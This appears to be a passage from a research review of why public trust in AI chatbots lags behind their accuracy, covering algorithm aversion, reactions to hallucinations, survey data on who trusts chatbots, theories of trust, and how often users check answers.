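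It's tempting to conclude that people are simply unfair to machines, but their beliefs in the first study complicate this. The table shows what share of predictions they thought came within five percentiles of the truth:

| | Saw neither | Saw only their own | Saw only the model's | Saw both | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Their own predictions | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

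(The last column follows from the average bonuses the two methods would have earned, $1.78 and $1.38 out of a possible $10.)

Every group was too optimistic about both the model and the human. Watching the model brought people's beliefs about it closer to the truth, so their loss of confidence was partly a correction, but they still misjudged how it compared with the human. Those who saw both sets of results still thought the model was slightly more accurate than they were, yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

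*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received a suggestion of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. People who believed the suggestion came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other participants. Algorithms also had more influence than people on predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. In another experiment, with money at stake, 88% bet on an algorithm over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves.

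The two sets of results are consistent because nobody in the later experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier studies who hadn't seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. So the aversion seems to come more from seeing a machine's errors than from a general dislike of machines. A first-time chatbot user is like the people guessing weights, while a regular user who has caught the chatbot inventing a reference is more like the admissions officers.

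Reviews of the wider literature also find no strong general aversion to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion (a fifth of a standard deviation), which varied with the task and with what researchers called the AI. Another review, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need personal treatment. Most factual questions meet the second condition, so better accuracy should eventually win people over if they notice it.

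### Reactions to errors by generative AI

Recent studies suggest that people react less dramatically to generative AI's errors. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. At least two people seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 18% of people's comments on hallucinations expressed distrust, twice the share for other factual errors. But 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes, and another 20% made future trust conditional on how the AI performed.

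People may even react too little to differences in how often a tool fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. They bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

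Errors reduced reliance, but not by much. A chance at the reward is worth $0.45 on average if the tool succeeds nine times in ten and $0.25 if it succeeds five times in ten, but bids fell by only $0.06 rather than $0.20. Participants also had to write the prompt and may have doubted their own skill, which could explain why bids were low but not so easily why they were so close together. People who had seen a fairly reliable tool valued it only slightly more than people who had seen an unreliable one, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See described. This might explain flat trust better than a special intolerance of machine errors would.

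The same experiment tested whether mistakes on easy tasks reduce trust the most. Half the participants saw the tool fail on its simplest diagrams, and half saw it fail on its most complex ones. The first group bid $0.23 on average and the second bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this holds for chatbots, users lose little more trust when a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word than when it fails at something difficult.

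Raw comparisons can also exaggerate the effect of errors. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise. Sometimes the recommendation contradicted someone who was already nearly certain, and that person presumably saw it as an obvious mistake. After such a recommendation, people revised their next estimate only 10.7% of the time, about half the usual rate of 22.0%. But once the analysis adjusted for the participant, the round and the recommendation, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. Most of the original gap seems to come from people who tend not to revise their estimates anyway.

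People also don't always give errors more weight. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and told them after each judgment whether it was. A mathematical model fitted to their choices suggested that they learned at different rates from the AI's right and wrong answers, giving more weight to whichever surprises were more informative. This is a sensible way to learn, and it means that an error by a confident AI could lower trust a lot even if people have no prejudice against machines.

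### How slowly trust comes back

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to measure how much confident errors damage trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and learned the result after each bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers, and the "AI" was a program that generated right and wrong answers to a set pattern. One group saw confidence levels that were a good guide to accuracy on all 60 questions. Another group saw reliable confidence levels for ten questions, then five wrong answers given with confidence of 70% or more, then reliable levels again for the last 45.

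Average bets were 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no statistically clear effect, while five lowered bets by about 1.4 cents. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors were still betting 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none, even though they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well, with 90% of their judgments correct against 92%.

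Confident errors on one kind of question also reduced trust on another. When the errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. If chatbot users generalise in the same way, an invented court case could make someone doubt a recipe from the same chatbot.

However, the average session lasted less than seven minutes, so "slow" recovery here means that trust had not returned within a few minutes. The experiment was too short to show whether users of a real chatbot forget an error over several weeks or remember it every time they open the app.

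Another problem is that this sort of asymmetry can explain low trust more easily than a flat trend. Suppose each good answer adds one point of trust and each noticed error removes four. With 20 errors in 100 answers, the gains and losses cancel and trust stays level. With 10 errors, trust gains 90 points and loses 40, so it rises. Even with a heavy penalty for errors, trust should start to rise once errors become rare enough, provided users register the good answers at all.

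A chatbot may limit the damage to trust by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with a social chatbot, self-correction was the only strategy that fixed the error without hurting the chatbot's credibility. Participants tended to see the error as an honest mistake made with incomplete information, but some did not fully regain their trust, and some decided that the chatbot's earlier friendliness had been manipulative. Self-correction also requires something to reveal the error, and people don't point out most hallucinations.

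### Judging an older or weaker model

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that people disagree about AI partly because they use different products. The Decoder reports that he described one group who had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes, and another who used the latest models for professional work. Willison adds that voice mode reports a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, so it is a model from the GPT-4o era. Most people would reasonably assume that the AI they can talk to is the best one available.

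Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, wrote in December 2023 that almost everyone in his audiences had used free ChatGPT but almost nobody had used GPT-4 (quoted in Willison, 2023). Three months later, also according to Willison, he put the share who had tried a model of that class at much less than 20%. Shows of hands at talks are weak evidence about the public, but in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 66% of participants used a free version.

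A little evidence suggests that fresh experience helps. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), participants from every field studied said their views had become more positive with exposure, especially where their organisation supported the tools. But people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, so those with the most exposure may have liked it from the start.

Outdated experience can't fully explain the lag in trust, because the free models improved too. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT's default model from 2024 to 2026 got a more accurate one without doing anything. Outdated experience best explains the doubts of people who tried a chatbot once, were unimpressed and left. It doesn't explain well why the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, who were still using a capable chatbot, named unreliability more often than any other concern.

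Karpathy's two groups also differ in what they use AI for. He sees the greatest progress in programming, mathematics and research, so someone who asks about train times and tax forms may accurately judge the part of AI that matters to them. Researchers could separate these possibilities with an experiment that nobody seems to have run. They would give a random half of lapsed users the newest model for a month, then ask both halves how many of its answers in 100 they expect to be wrong.

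### Improvement that users can't see

When a model gets a date right that its predecessor would have got wrong, the user sees no sign that an error was avoided.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that feedback matters. Students answered difficult reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer every time (the helpful model), half the time, or never (the unhelpful model). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model far more, accepting its advice 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unhelpful model. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the unhelpful model 48%, and the researchers concluded that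 the two were about equally persuasive.

If people can't distinguish an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice errors falling from 20% of answers to 10%. Errors are somewhat easier to notice in everyday use than on these questions, which were so hard that students in an earlier test got fewer than half right when choosing between two options. Broken code won't run, and a user sent to a closed restaurant will find it closed. But people get no such check on many of the answers they ask a chatbot for.

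Participants relied heavily on the helpful model from the start and became more cautious only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. That fits the idea that errors affect trust much more than successes do, although trust that starts high also has little room to grow.

Trust might fail to rise because users can't see the model improving, but that doesn't explain why trust is low. Users who can't tell when a chatbot is right can't see most of its errors either, and in these experiments that left them trusting it. The low trust in the polls must have another cause, such as the few errors people do catch, or news coverage.

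### Harder questions and subtler errors

People may also respond to a better model by asking it harder questions. Suppose a model gets 4% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong, and one in ten of a user's questions is hard. The user's overall error rate is 7.6%. A new model then halves both rates, and the user is impressed enough to make three in ten questions hard. The overall error rate is now 7.4%, so the user sees almost as many errors as before and has no reason to report more trust, even though the model has improved on both kinds of question.

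The evidence for such a shift is weak. In the Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who had used AI to analyse data rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and the share who had used it for school or work projects rose from 24% to 27%. But the question changed between polls, and analysing data isn't always harder than looking something up. AI companies could find out whether the shift happened by grading the difficulty of a random sample of users' questions from each year.

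If the errors that remain are harder to spot, that works better as a reason for people to stay doubtful than as an explanation of why they do. Models may have lost their obvious errors first, plausibly because those are the easiest for developers to find and fix. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the share of errors that users notice falls from a half to a quarter. In 100 answers, noticed errors fall from 10 to 2.5, and unnoticed ones from 10 to 7.5. Users would see a 75% improvement when the real one was 50%, so their trust should grow more than the improvement warrants.

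### Trust as a verdict on the AI industry

People who tell a pollster that they hardly ever trust AI may be expressing a view of the companies that make it, or of what it will do to their jobs. Those views soured between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who said the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

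Trust stayed flat in the same polls, so it can't simply follow these feelings. But better accuracy may have pushed trust up while growing hostility pushed it down by about the same amount. The published totals can't confirm or exclude this. Pollsters could test it by asking half their respondents how much they trust "information generated by AI" and the other half how often the chatbot they use gets facts right. If hostility to the industry is lowering trust, it should affect answers to the first question much more than answers to the second.

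### Is the doubt reasonable?

An error rate is an average, so it can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. Users often have to decide whether to check an answer, and even a large improvement in the model can leave that decision unchanged. Suppose checking takes five minutes and always reveals a mistake, while acting on a wrong answer loses an hour. OpenAI measured major errors in about one in five GPT-4o answers. At that rate, a person who skips the check loses 12 minutes on average. At gpt-5-main's rate the average loss is seven minutes, so a sensible person still checks. Only at gpt-5-thinking's rate does it fall below five minutes, to about three. If that person has meanwhile moved on to questions where a mistake loses two hours, the average loss is back up to nearly six minutes.

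This is a good reason to check an answer, but not to throw away one that could be checked, because that loses whatever was right in it. In the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that people who had seen five confident errors went on to win an average of 158 cents, compared with 207 cents for people who had seen none, largely because they stayed wary of the AI after it had gone back to normal. The admissions officers would have earned about 29% more on average from the model's predictions than from their own.

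Expertise does not stop people from dismissing useful advice. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored the advice, whether it came from people or from an algorithm, and when an algorithm's advice was available, they were less accurate than the public. The study used only three forecasts, so the accuracy result could depend on the choice of questions.

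Whether such losses carry over to chatbots depends on what doubters do instead. The admissions officers' only alternative was their own predictions, which were worse. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about a tax deadline can check the tax authority's website, which takes a few minutes and is probably more reliable. If they rely on a half-remembered date instead, their doubt has made them worse informed. Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants' choice a mistake because they had measured the accuracy of both options. For most everyday uses of a chatbot, nobody has measured how accurate people are when they decide not to rely on it.

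Overreliance and underreliance can also occur in the same group. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help and could check its answers. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. A campaign to make the public more trusting, or more sceptical, would therefore reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

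## Who trusts chatbots, and what does their trust rest on?

Americans who use AI every day are four times as likely to trust its information as those who never use it. Trust also varies with education, income and country. Hardly anyone who trusts a chatbot has measured how often it is right, so their trust must rest largely on other things, such as a familiar brand or the belief that someone else is checking.

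### Half of Americans have at least some trust

In November 2025 NORC asked 1,090 American adults how much they trusted the information provided by AI. Five percent said a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none at all. The half with at least some trust is much larger than the fifth who told Quinnipiac that they could usually trust AI, probably because "some trust" is an easy answer to give.

Trust varied more with how often people used AI than with anything else in the survey. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Of those who never used it, 43% had no trust at all, compared with 2% of daily users. Trust also rose with income, from 35% of people earning under $30,000 a year to 58% of those earning $100,000 or more. It didn't differ by race or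 ethnicity.

Some groups may trust AI more simply because more of them use it. The last column of the table roughly tests this by applying the same two figures to every group. Users get the average trust of all users, about 68%, and non-users get the 20% that NORC found among non-users.

| | Use AI in personal life | Some or a lot of trust | Trust expected from use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 54% | 52% |
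| Women | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| High school or less | 50% | 41% | 44% |
| Some college | 60% | 48% | 49% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 78% | 61% | 57% |
| Aged 18–29 | 73% | 55% | 55% |
| Aged 30–44 | 65% | 42% | 51% |
| Aged 45–59 | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| Aged 60 or over | 50% | 50% | 44% |

On this estimate, differences in use could account for about two thirds of the gap between the most and least educated groups and half of the gap between men and women. The true shares may be larger, because the calculation leaves out how often each group uses AI.

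AI use predicts trust poorly across age groups. People aged 30 to 44 trust AI nine points less than their use would suggest, and people over 60 trust it six points more. NORC suggests that people aged 30 to 44 are warier because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. But people aged 45 to 59 saw the same bubbles as adults, so it is hard to see why the younger group would be warier. Each age group contains only a few hundred people, so some of the pattern may be chance.

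### Does use build trust, or does trust lead to use?

NORC takes its results as a sign that familiarity builds confidence. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, found a similar gap in an international survey, where 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The institute interprets the gap mainly in the other direction, with trust as one of the factors that decide whether people start using chatbots.

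Both readings fit the American figures almost perfectly. Suppose that half of all adults trust AI and nobody changes their mind. If 85% of those who trust it use it, and 38% of those who don't trust it use it anyway, a survey would find trust among 69% of users and 19% of non-users. Suppose instead that everyone starts with a 20% chance of trusting AI, and that using it raises the chance to 68%. The survey results would be nearly the same, even though experience explains the whole gap in the second case and none of it in the first.

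General optimism about technology might also lead someone both to try a chatbot and to believe it. Of the people with some or a lot of trust in AI, 56% expected it to make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 5% of people with no trust.

Surveying the same people more than once can help show which change came first. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed American employees three times. They distinguished calculative trust (roughly, a judgment that the benefits are worth the risks) from cognitive trust (a belief that the system is competent) and affective trust (a feeling of attachment or security). Calculative trust led to more cognitive trust later, which in turn led to more affective trust, and the influence also ran in the other direction. So existing trust can build more trust, but these results leave open whether using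 AI created it in the first place.

Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* examines the question more directly, using a panel of Americans surveyed six times between late 2024 and mid-2025 about their favourite chatbot. Ehrhardt tests whether people become more willing to hand tasks over after their trust rises. The analysis compares each person with their own average, so a permanent trait such as optimism can't by itself create a link between trust and delegation. The conference abstract describes these tests but reports no results. Only 434 of the original 1,007 people answered the sixth survey, and those who had lost interest in AI may have been the most likely to drop out.

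Direct evidence that use raises trust is weak. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in AI generally, used a chatbot, and then rated their trust in that chatbot. The second rating averaged 3.85, against 3.57 for the first. But people might rate a particular, pleasant chatbot above "AI" without having changed their minds, much as many Americans think better of their own representative than of Congress. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the conversation.

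Jones and colleagues and Dietvorst and colleagues ran more convincing experiments, in which people could see how well a model had done. These show that experience can raise or lower trust. Whether use builds trust therefore depends on whether users find out how well the model does, and on what they find.

National trends don't suggest that use reliably builds trust. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that use has risen markedly since 2022 while trust has fallen. Use may still have raised trust among new users while worries about jobs or misinformation lowered it for everyone, but any such gain was too small to offset the decline.

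### Differences between countries

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out from November 2024 to January 2025. In emerging economies 57% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI regularly (80% against 58%) and to have had some training in it (50% against 32%). India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stood out for high trust and use, while Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia scored relatively high among advanced economies.

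Across all 47 countries, trust was higher among people who were younger, had been to university, earned more or had AI training. The gap between the two groups of countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, but differences in who took the survey may still explain part of it. Regular use by 80% of adults seems too high for countries where many people have little internet access, so the samples there probably include too many people with good access.

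People in the study were also asked about AI systems in general, and they thought better of the systems' technical ability than of their safety, security or ethical use. Someone who expects a chatbot to get the facts right might still count as distrustful because they worry about what it does with their data.

The gap between men and women doesn't appear everywhere. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine trusted them, with little difference by sex. Search engines show these answers whether or not people want them, so the comparison depends less on who has chosen to use AI. This is consistent with the estimate above that use accounts for part of the American gap. Women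 in the six countries were still less likely than men to expect generative AI to improve their lives.

### Three accounts of trusting what you can't check

Most people who ask a chatbot about a tax rule couldn't explain how the chatbot works or say how often it makes mistakes. Much the same is true when they take a pill or board a plane, and social scientists were studying this kind of trust long before chatbots existed.

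The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in a book first published in 1968 that trust allows people to act without full knowledge. A person who puts money in a bank behaves as if the bank will return it, and doesn't have to prepare for every way the bank might fail. Distrust is also a way of coping with uncertainty, but it takes more work, because the distrustful person has to check things and make other arrangements. People can't inspect something as large as the banking system themselves, so they assume that it has internal controls and that everyone else trusts it too.

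If Luhmann is right, trust should make a chatbot less effort to use, and visible safeguards should matter a lot. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) supports the first prediction. Trust was strongly linked with how useful and easy to use students found a chatbot, and through those perceptions with their intention to use it. It had no significant direct link with intention. The paper's explanation is that students with little trust check the answers or keep to low-stakes tasks, which makes the chatbot more work and less help.

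In a statistical model by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people's confidence in laws and institutions influenced their trust in AI more than their knowledge of AI, the benefits they expected, or the risks they worried about. Four in five people also said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. These findings give only moderate support to the idea that trust rests on safeguards, because people who are trusting by nature may report confidence in both AI and the institutions around it, and it is easy to agree that a safeguard would help.

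In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens examined where people meet the systems they depend on. He used "expert systems" to mean bodies of professional and technical knowledge, such as medicine or aviation (the term has a different meaning in computing). Few airline passengers understand aeronautics, but they meet the cabin crew, whose calm reassures them. Giddens called such meetings "access points", and they can sustain or damage trust in the whole system, depending on how they go.

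A chat window is an access point to a system that almost no user understands. On this account, one conspicuous mistake should damage trust well beyond its own subject. This happened in the betting game, where confident errors in maths also lowered bets on trivia. People who have never used a chatbot have no access point of their own and must rely on what others tell them. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because a nervous pilot may know that something is wrong with the plane, whereas a chatbot can sound equally calm whether its answer is right or invented.

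In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because learning from others would do them little good if they believed everything. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the informant is knowledgeable and well-meaning. Others assess the message, mostly by comparing it with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust in general, since someone who is alert to errors can safely believe more of what they hear.

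The split between competence and good intentions matches the Melbourne study, where people rated AI's abilities above its safety and ethics. People should also become more vigilant when they learn how an informant can go wrong. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), students who said they understood language models better did trust ChatGPT less, though those who used it more trusted it more. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found instead that people with greater AI literacy trusted AI more. Their definition of literacy includes feeling able to use AI effectively, and a person can use a chatbot well without knowing why it invents references.

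The three accounts imply different outcomes if a company halves its chatbot's error rate and tells nobody. Luhmann's suggests that trust would hardly change, because the visible safeguards would not have changed. Giddens's implies that trust would rise slowly among users as embarrassing encounters became rarer, and later, if at all, among everyone else. The account by Sperber and colleagues implies that trust would rise mainly where people can find out whether an answer was right. The feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this last prediction, but it lasted only five conversations, too short to test the others.

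### What takes the place of a reputation

A neighbour who recommends a terrible plumber will hear about it and will probably be more careful next time. This is part of why it's reasonable to believe neighbours. They expect to meet you again, they want you to keep believing them, and other people can tell you whether they are usually right. Professionals have even more to lose if they give bad advice.

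A chatbot has no reputation of its own to lose when it gives a false answer. Its developer does, but one bad answer is a tiny part of a reputation built on billions of others. The developer can also replace the model behind a familiar name, as OpenAI did twice in six months in 2026, so a user's past experience may be with a model the chatbot no longer uses. And people who pass on a false answer often take the blame for it, as when judges fined lawyers, not OpenAI, for citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

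Trust in a chatbot isn't irrational just because the chatbot has no reputation to protect. Thermometers have none either, and we believe them because they usually work and their makers have reasons to keep it that way. But makers and independent laboratories can test a thermometer for nearly everything it will be used for, which they can't do with a chatbot.

A chatbot's brand serves partly as its reputation. Simon and colleagues found that 29% of people across the six countries they surveyed trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, and 12% each trusted Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored under 10%, largely because few people had heard of them. Trust therefore depends partly on how well known a brand is, but being well known isn't enough by itself, since in Britain more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

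The influence of other people is harder to determine. Luhmann gives it a lot of weight, but few Americans say it affects them. When AP-NORC asked in 2026 what would make people very or extremely likely to consider information factual, 49% chose verification by scientists, while 12% chose their friends and family thinking it true and 11% chose most people thinking so. Verification by an AI came last, at 9%. People may well underestimate how much their friends influence them, so these answers are poor evidence that peers don't matter.

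The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public tools over the ones their employer provides. An employer's approval could reassure workers that someone has vetted a tool, but these employees either don't need that reassurance or get it from the tool's brand.

Habit seems to matter to a minority of people who use chatbots for news. Of these users, 24% told the Reuters Institute that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things, though people tend to under-report habit. More of them mentioned depth of explanation (42%) or speed (39%). Accuracy was not among the most common reasons, perhaps because users couldn't observe it.

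### Rules at work, in education and in newsrooms

Groups can also make rules about when to use a chatbot and who must check its answers. If the rules work, outsiders don't need to trust the model. A newspaper's readers can instead trust the editor, and a law firm's clients can trust the partner who signs the filing.

Many workplaces have no such rules, or none that their staff know about. Only two in five employees told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that their workplace had a policy on generative AI. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and three in five had seen or heard of colleagues using it inappropriately. Some of these breaches have little to do with false answers. Uploading confidential sales figures to a public chatbot breaks a rule even if its answers are correct.

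Hiding AI use may undermine workplace rules more than breaking them does. More than half of the employees avoided revealing that they had used AI and presented its work as their own. A manager who doesn't know which reports came from a chatbot can't tell which ones need extra checking. Colleagues also miss the chance to learn from each other's mistakes, so each has to find out separately that the chatbot is bad at, say, reading contracts.

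Students behave in much the same way. In the same study, 83% used AI regularly in their studies, but only half said their school or university had policies on responsible use. Most had broken rules or guidelines, and two thirds had hidden their use of AI. Students have an extra reason to hide it, because a teacher may treat it as cheating. A rule meant to protect learning can therefore also discourage students from asking whether an answer is right.

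Newsrooms show what the audience makes of such rules. Simon and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would be with news produced in different ways:

| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% |

Adding a human check to AI-written news raised comfort by nine points, and putting the journalist in charge raised it by another 22. More people were also comfortable with AI correcting grammar (55%) than acting as a presenter (19%). People seem to want a person to be responsible for the story, and a check before publication only partly satisfies them.

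Only 33% of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. A rule that requires checking will therefore mostly reassure people who already trust the newsroom, unless outsiders can see that its staff follow the rule.

### Trust in competing sources

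Low trust in chatbots is less significant if people don't trust other sources either. AP-NORC asked Americans in 2024 and 2026 how much they trusted 15 sources for information about the government. The table shows five of them.

| | A great deal or quite a bit, 2024 | 2026 | At least a moderate amount, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 3% | 7% | 18% | 29% |
| Social media | 10% | 12% | 33% | 35% |
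| Federal agencies | 18% | 11% | 48% | 44% |
| National newspapers | 18% | 20% | 50% | 51% |
| Public TV or radio | 23% | 27% | 53% | 55% |

Chatbots trail federal agencies in trust by four points on the stricter measure, down from 15, and by 15 points on the looser one, down from 30. Much of the narrowing on the stricter measure, and most of it on the looser one, came from chatbots gaining trust.

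The agencies' seven-point fall was the largest for any of the 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). But trust moved in opposite directions in the two parties. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in the agencies fell from 72% to 41% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. Both parties were judging the same agencies, so a shared view of their accuracy can't explain the opposite shifts. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, people seem to have been reacting to whose side the informant was on.

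Surveys differ on whether the news media are losing trust. AP-NORC found almost no change in trust in national newspapers. But Pew Research Center's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* put the share of Americans with at least some trust in national news organisations at 56%, down 11 points since March 2025. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) also found declines for most of the outlets it measured. The surveys started at different times, and AP-NORC asked only about information on the government, so all three findings could be right.

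Only 6% of people in Britain trust chatbot answers about the news, compared with 30% who trust most news most of the time, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Publishing trends for 2026*. The worldwide figures are 20% and 37%. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, which is higher than the 37% of the general public who trust the news. That isn't a fair comparison, though, because people who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in news and may trust ordinary journalism more as well.

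These surveys don't show that people who gave up on one source moved to chatbots. The share of Americans who go to a chatbot first to check election news rose from under 0.5% in 2024 to 4% in 2026, but AP-NORC interviewed different people each time. Far more, 37%, start with an internet search. Many of them will find an AI-generated answer at the top of the page, whether or not they trust chatbots enough to ask one. In mid-2025, 61% of Americans told Simon and colleagues that they had seen such an answer in the past week.

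## Why do people who doubt chatbots still act on their answers?

At least a quarter of American adults doubt AI's information and use it for research anyway. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 76% said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 51% had used it to research a topic. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults belong to both groups, which is more than half of those who research with AI.

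Doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it are separate steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that studies often fail to separate them. Of the 18 studies in their review's table, nearly all examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. Much of what we know about checking therefore comes from surveys in which people describe their own habits.

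### What people say about checking

Two companies ran such surveys in April 2026. F-Secure, a security company, published *AI chatbots* (2026), and Clear Spark Digital, a marketing firm whose services include original survey research, published *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026). Striking results are good publicity for both companies, so their numbers are rough guides at best.

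F-Secure surveyed 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain. Among chatbot users, 89.5% said that checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly. Another 34.6% checked sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never.

In a survey of 2,127 American adults by the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital, 78.5% said they had made a real-life decision based on information from AI, though that could be a choice of restaurant. Of the AI users, 17.4% said they always verified the information, and about 12% said they rarely or never did. The respondents were not typical Americans. The firm recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 2.4% had never used AI to find information. About half of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues two months earlier didn't use chatbots.

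The share who rarely or never check was three times as high in one survey as in the other. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the security company's figure applies, according to its summary, to answers "that sound confident".

People also count different things as checking. In the American survey, 72% of AI users used Google, 46% looked at the sources the AI cited, and 41% asked the same AI a follow-up question. F-Secure found that about one in five of those who checked asked the same chatbot again, and warns that this isn't independent verification. A model that never learned a date may well give the same wrong date when asked again.

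Asking a different AI may work better than searching the web. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI gave more accurate answers, while those who searched the web did not. However, the researchers had made the first chatbot answer half the questions wrongly, so a second chatbot without this change had a good chance of being right. Two ordinary chatbots that learned from similar text could make the same mistake.

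### What the records show

Behavioural records suggest that people open sources much less often than the surveys imply. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app record their browsing throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary. Nearly nine in ten of those summaries cited at least three sources, but users clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

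Users also clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and they were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%).

The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because they appear more often for some kinds of searches than others. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when the clocks change wants only the date. Pew Research Center also had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page.

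The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but users can check a summary without clicking, by comparing it with the snippets below it or searching again. They may also already know the answer.

Users question answers more often in chat logs. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on in the rest.

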